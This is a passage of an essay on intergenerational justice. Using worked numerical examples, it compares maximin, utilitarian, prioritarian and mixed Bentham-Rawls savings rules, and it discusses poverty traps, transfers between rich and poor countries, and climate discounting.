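Cairns and Martinet's fishery model illustrates the trade-off. A fish stock of size S grows by S(1 − S) a year before fishing. If overfishing has reduced it to 0.2, people can catch 0.16 a year forever, which may be too little to live on decently. To rebuild the stock, they could catch only half of it each year, starting at 0.1. The catch then rises as the stock recovers, passes 0.16 once the stock reaches 0.32, and approaches 0.25, the most the fishery can sustain.

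The fishery also shows that sacrifice does not always help. When the stock is above 0.5, the maximin value is already 0.25, and catching less cannot raise it. Where sacrifice could help, it still achieves nothing if people waste what they give up. In the resource economy, where the maximin value is 1.5, people who consumed only 1.2 but invested nothing would still lower that value, because they would use up the resource without adding any capital.

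Cairns and Martinet distrust the usual measure of "genuine savings" because it can be positive while consumption is unsustainable. The measure adds changes in natural stocks to ordinary saving, but generally values them at prices derived from discounted welfare. Cairns and Martinet would instead value the stocks by what each contributes to the maximin value, although they admit that such prices are difficult to find even in simple models.

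In *Growth and Long-Run Sustainability*, Cairns and Martinet (2019) study economies in which welfare grows while staying below a rising maximin value. Growth must stop once welfare catches up with that value, so a society that sacrifices little or quickly raises its consumption reaches its limit sooner and at a lower level.

The gauge answers half of Solow's objection. Under it, saving by the poor no longer counts as a mistake, but they still have no reason to save. A society that stays at 1.5 for ever and one that grows to 3 both pass the test, because the maximin value never falls in either. Choosing between them requires another principle, which must also justify the sacrifice the poor make by saving.

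The saving that would lift later generations out of poverty is hardest for the poor first generation that would have to do it. According to *Why wait?* (2026), which compares rules for decisions over time in biology, economics and machine learning, people close to subsistence can barely save, and the return needed to justify any given growth in their consumption becomes very large. This holds even if they are patient and care about the future, because they have very little they can do without.

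### Who makes the sacrifice

The discussion so far has treated everyone in a generation as equally rich or poor. *Intragenerational Inequality Aversion and Intergenerational Equity* (Cairns, Del Campo and Martinet, 2021) divides the world into a rich country and a poor one, which have the same technology and can each invest only at home. It examines what happens when a planner sustains the highest possible level of world consumption.

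The poor country has less capital, so an additional unit produces more output there. The planner therefore has the poor country consume as little as possible and invest the rest, while the rich country runs down its capital to keep world consumption constant. This continues until the two countries have equal capital stocks.

The output function from the earlier economy, 10√K, shows roughly how large the effect is. The poor country has 4 units of capital and produces 20, while the rich one has 16 and produces 40. If neither changes its stock, together they can consume 60 forever. The planner's path sustains total consumption of about 62.9, which the two countries eventually split equally. Until then, the rich country consumes all of it and the poor country nothing.

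Few people would call this fair, and it happens because the planner counts only the world total. Cairns and colleagues therefore let the planner also care about inequality within each generation. The stronger this concern, the less the poor country has to give up, but the lower the welfare the world can sustain. The poor country still grows and the rich one still shrinks. If the concern becomes infinite, so that only the worse-off country counts in each generation, the planner may not ask the poor country for any sacrifice, so it stays at 20 forever and the poverty trap returns.

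Cairns and colleagues present the intermediate cases as a way to avoid perpetuating the first generation's poverty, since an egalitarian path in these cases calls for growth in the poor country. But without transfers, the poor country's present inhabitants must still make that growth possible by consuming less than they produce.

When Cairns and colleagues allow the rich country to invest in the poor one, the best plan moves capital there as fast as possible and gives the rich country as little return on it as possible. If 6 units of capital could move at once in the example, each country would have 10 units and produce 31.6. World consumption would be 63.2, slightly more than under the plan without transfers. The poor country would gain immediately, while the rich country would drop from 40 to 31.6. Transfers also ease Solow's paradox, because the rich give up consumption to benefit both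 today's poor and their successors. If every country is poor, no country can make the transfer, and growth again depends on poor people consuming less.

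## How other rules weigh a poor present against a richer future

In the earlier example, if the first generation consumes 19, every later generation can consume 22.36 instead of 20. Maximin forbids this saving. A better rule would permit it without requiring too much sacrifice from people who are already poor. Economists have mostly looked for such a rule among those that add up the welfare of all generations.

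### Adding up welfare

The simplest such rule, undiscounted utilitarianism, counts every generation's welfare equally. Suppose welfare equals consumption. An endless series of generations has an infinite total with or without the saving, so we have to compare running totals. After two generations the total is 41.36 with the saving and 40 without it, and the difference grows by 2.36 with each further generation, so saving is better under this rule.

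But the rule would also justify a much larger sacrifice. If the first generation consumed nothing, it would pass on 24 units of capital, and every later generation could consume 48.99. This plan is ahead of the modest one by the second generation and stays ahead, so the rule ranks starving the first generation above having it give up 1 unit.

The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey studied a less extreme version in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). He assumed that welfare has a ceiling, which he called bliss, and looked for the path with the smallest total shortfall from it. *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, a commentary on the article, gives his rule for how much to save at any moment:

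saving × welfare from one more unit of consumption = bliss − present welfare.

Under plausible assumptions, undiscounted utilitarianism can require the first generations to save more than 60 per cent of national product, according to *The Mixed Bentham-Rawls Intertemporal Choice Criterion and Rawls’ Just Savings Principle* (Figuieres, Long and Tidball, 2016). Rawls wanted to rule out such heavy sacrifices for much richer descendants.

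Discounted utilitarianism gives each generation's welfare a fraction β of the weight of the one before. It approves the saving of 1 unit when 2.36 × (β + β² + β³ + …) is greater than 1, so β must exceed about 0.30. If generations are 25 years apart, it approves the saving at discount rates of up to about 5 per cent a year.

Discounting also ends accumulation. If β is ½, the economy should stop at 25 units of capital, where every generation can consume 50. But as long as welfare equals consumption, the best plan still has the first generation consume nothing, because each unit it saves more than doubles by the next generation. Discounting eases the first generation's burden only if the discount rate is higher, or if extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot.

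Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible", though he used a discount rate later in the same article. Roemer (2009), in *The ethics of distribution in a warming planet*, accepts one reason for discounting, that later generations may not exist. If humanity has a fixed chance p of dying out in each period, a utilitarian should multiply welfare by 1 − p for every period that passes. The economist Nicholas Stern put this chance at 0.1 per cent a year, so welfare a century from now keeps 90 per cent of its weight. William Nordhaus discounted welfare at 1.5 per cent a year, which leaves 22 per cent after a century. Roemer objects that Nordhaus's figure is based on market interest rates, which depend on how impatient people are about their own lives.

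The dispute continues in climate policy. In a winter 2025–26 article, the Cato Institute says much of the volatility in estimates of the social cost of carbon (the monetary damage from emissions) comes from differences in discount rates. It calls the choice of rate "inherently unscientific".

A discount rate as low as Stern's does little to help a poor first generation. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre, in *Intergenerational justice when future worlds are uncertain*, study an economy where people can invest in capital and education. With so little discounting, the sum of welfare becomes infinite on many paths. If we then compare paths by their running totals, faster growth always ranks higher, and as growth approaches the fastest possible rate, the first generation's welfare approaches zero.

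A higher discount rate puts the distant future at risk instead. In the oil economy of the previous section, people could consume 1.5 a year forever by investing their resource rents. An extra unit of capital there yields 25 per cent a year at first, but the return falls as capital accumulates. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, the return drops below the discount rate after 32 years, and people can raise the discounted sum by consuming more at once and leaving less. With a rate of 1 per cent, this happens after 192 years. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long point out that any positive rate leads to consumption that falls towards zero, even though people could have kept it constant.

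### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarianism, which Wall saw behind Rawls's savings principle, could also protect the first generation, by giving its losses more weight. A common formula adds up

c^(1−η) / (1 − η)

for every generation, where c is its consumption and η measures aversion to inequality. (When η is 1, the logarithm of c takes the formula's place.) When η is 0, only the total matters. When η is 3, a small gain to someone with 20 counts eight times as much as the same gain to someone with 40.

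Suppose there is only one later generation, which keeps its capital intact. If the first generation saves, it loses 1 and the second gains 2.36. The saving is ruled out only if η, which measures the priority given to the worse off, exceeds about 11, and Nordhaus used 2. Even a strong priority for the worse off therefore permits the saving.

With more generations, the loss stays the same while the gains add up. If there is no discounting and no last generation, the gains eventually outweigh the loss at every finite η. For a fixed number of generations, maximin is the extreme case of priority to the worse off, as people often think, because a high enough η makes the loss outweigh the gains. In an endless series no finite η is high enough, so maximin disagrees with every one of these rules about whether the first generation may save.

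The formula also limits how much the first generation must save. When η is above 1, welfare has a ceiling of zero, so Ramsey's rule applies. Saving × c^(−η) must equal c^(1−η) / (η − 1), which means that people save c / (η − 1), or a share 1/η of output. (In the 10√K economy this works if η is above 2. Ramsey treated time as continuous, so the last column below shows the rate of consumption at the start.)

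| η | Later generations needed to justify saving 1 | Initial consumption under Ramsey's rule, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 13.33 |
| 11 | 1 | 18.18 |
| 21 | 3 | 19.05 |
| 51 | 13 | 19.61 |
| 101 | 168 | 19.80 |

With an η of about 20, this looks like the rule we wanted, because the first generation saves roughly 1 unit out of 20. But with an η of 21, a very small gain to someone with 20 counts about 2 million times as much as the same gain to someone with 40, and few people who accept trade-offs at all would accept that one among their contemporaries. With a more ordinary η, such as 3, the first generation must give up a third of its income.

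Roemer considers it ad hoc to build inequality aversion into a utilitarian sum. His complaint has some force here, since we would be choosing η to get the savings rate we already thought fair. But a prioritarian can reply that η represents a moral view about who should benefit, and that we have to test such views against cases.

### Adding a safeguard to the sum

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky tried to protect the distant future without giving up discounting. Chichilnisky (1995), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, requires that neither the present nor the future be a dictator. The present dictates if, once a rule prefers one stream of welfare to another, no change to sufficiently distant generations could reverse the ranking. Discounted utilitarianism fails this test whenever welfare has an upper and a lower limit. The future dictates if only the long run matters.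 Her criterion combines the two:

(1 − θ) × discounted sum of welfare + θ × long-run level of welfare,

where θ is a weight between 0 and 1.

A rule that values both the discounted sum and the long-run level often has no best path. Suppose each generation counts a fifth as much as the one before and has 20 units, and at most one generation can save 1 unit so that all later ones have 22.36. If the first generation saves, the discounted sum falls by 0.41, because the later gains, once discounted, are worth less than the unit given up. If the second saves, the sum falls by only 0.08, and if the third saves, by 0.016. The long-run level rises to 22.36 in each case. It is therefore always better to leave the saving to the next generation, but if every generation does so, nobody saves and the long-run gain is lost. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long show that the same problem arises in the standard growth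 model.

They replace the long-run term with the welfare of the worst-off generation. Their mixed Bentham-Rawls criterion, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham and Rawls, is

(1 − θ) × discounted sum of welfare + θ × welfare of the worst-off generation.

Suppose again that welfare equals consumption, and give the generations weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on. The saving raises the discounted sum from 40 to 41.36 and lowers the worst-off level from 20 to 19. It passes if 1.36 × (1 − θ) is greater than θ, that is, if θ is below about 0.58.

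A plan with smaller sacrifices can pass at a much higher weight on the worst-off generation. Suppose each of the first four generations consumes 19.99 and invests the rest of its output. Their savings compound, and from the fifth generation on everyone can consume about 21.43. The worst-off level falls by only 0.01, so the plan passes at any θ below about 0.94. This follows from a general result that Ha-Huy and Nguyen (2019) prove in *Saving and dissaving under Ramsey-Rawls criterion*. If an economy has little capital and the return on it exceeds the discount rate, the best plan includes some saving however much weight the worst-off generation gets, as long as the discounted sum keeps some weight too. This is because a small sacrifice shared by many early generations raises the discounted sum by far more than it lowers the minimum.

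Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long simulated an economy that starts with half the capital it would eventually have under discounted utilitarianism. That rule gives the first generation barely 70 per cent of the eventual level of consumption, while maximin gives every generation close to 90 per cent. The mixed criterion, with θ at 0.5, gives the first generation about 82 per cent. Consumption stays at that level for five generations while capital builds up, and then rises. Welfare takes about eight generations to reach the maximin level, compared with five under discounted utilitarianism.

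This seems a reasonable compromise, but it is unclear why θ should be 0.5, especially since the meaning of that number depends on how we scale the discount weights. If we halve them all, to ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, each generation still counts half as much as the one before. But the threshold for saving 1 unit drops from 0.58 to 0.40, so the rule with θ = 0.5 now rejects saving that it approved before.

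Ha-Huy and Nguyen offer an interpretation that fixes the scale of the discount weights by making them add up to 1. A planner favours one set of weights but isn't sure of it. θ measures this doubt, and to that extent the planner assumes the weights that make the plan look worst, which put all the weight on the worst-off generation. The threshold is then 0.40. This is a coherent way to describe caution, but it seems strange as an account of fairness, because a planner who felt certain about the discount rate would owe the worst-off generation nothing extra.

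Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long argue instead from the original position, with parties who represent family lines. A family line resembles one person, who may discount later consumption, but it also consists of many people, the poorest of whom have a special claim. This argument supports including both terms but does not determine how to balance them, and it depends on the assumption about family lines that Rawls later gave up.

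Figuieres and colleagues see the criterion as a way to make Rawls's just savings principle precise, since it can produce the same two stages. In their worked example, a higher θ makes the poorest generations better off and lengthens the early period of equal consumption. But the criterion only partly resembles Rawls's principle, because the discount rate, not the needs of just institutions, determines how much capital a poor economy builds up. Rawls thought that a need to correct utilitarianism by discounting was a sign of having "started from an incorrect conception".

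### When the future would be poorer

So far the later generations have been at least as well off as the first. Suppose instead that the first generation consumes 20 but does damage that will leave its only successor with 15. If giving up 4 units would raise that successor to 15.1, maximin requires the first generation to do so, because the lowest level would rise. The same rule forbids the first generation to give up 1 unit so that endless successors can have 22.36. Maximin thus requires a generation to give up almost any amount to help poorer successors, but nothing to help richer ones.

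In *Climate Justice in Theory and Practice*, a 2025 Porchlight excerpt, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein begins from the principle that each person counts equally "no matter when they live". Undiscounted utilitarianism and maximin both respect this principle but disagree about both of these cases, so the principle alone can't decide between them.

Priority to the worse off has a milder form of the same asymmetry. The rate at which it discounts consumption, as opposed to welfare, is roughly

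δ + ηg,

where δ is the discount rate on welfare and g is the growth rate of consumption. Take δ as 0.1 per cent and η as 2. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, an extra unit a century from now counts about a sixtieth as much as one today. If consumption shrinks by 1 per cent a year, it counts nearly seven times as much. The poorer future has a much stronger claim, but the size of the costs and gains still matters.

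Roemer warns against assuming the growth rate in advance, since whether later people are richer depends partly on the policy under discussion. This is especially important for climate change, because an economist who assumes continued growth will discount the damage heavily, even though severe damage might stop that growth.

Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre (2008), in *A dynamic analysis of human welfare in a warming planet*, reject discounted utilitarianism and apply maximin directly to the climate. They measure the quality of life by consumption, leisure adjusted for education, the stock of knowledge and the state of the biosphere. Their generations are 25 years apart, and most of their data come from the United States. In the case Roemer describes, emissions fall enough to stabilise carbon in the atmosphere at 363 parts per million within two generations, a level the world passed long ago.

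The best maximin path gives every generation a quality of life about 1.31 times its level in 2000. Consumption settles about a third above its 2000 level, and the stock of knowledge settles at nearly three times its 2000 level. So maximin need not hold people at their present standard of living. If the existing stocks can support a better life for everyone, maximin requires society to use them that way.

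Llavador and colleagues also consider a rule that fixes a growth rate and then makes the first generation as well off as possible. With growth of 1 per cent a year, the first generation gets 1.30 instead of 1.31, a loss of less than 1 per cent. The second gets about 1.67, and the fourth about 2.74. Maximin rules out this path, even though the second generation alone gains about 32 times what the first gives up.

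Roemer sees no obvious reason why early generations should sacrifice for later ones, but he concedes that such a small sacrifice "might well be appealing". He also admits that no ethical theory determines which growth rate to choose. The second rule therefore has the same gap as the mixed criterion, which gives no basis for choosing θ.

The sacrifice looks small partly because the first generation in this model, unlike Solow's poor society, already lives better than Americans did in 2000. In a later summary of their work with Roemer, Llavador and Silvestre include poorer countries and conclude that the world could limit warming to 2°C while the quality of life in developed countries grows by 1 per cent a year. Less developed countries would grow faster at first and catch up within three generations.
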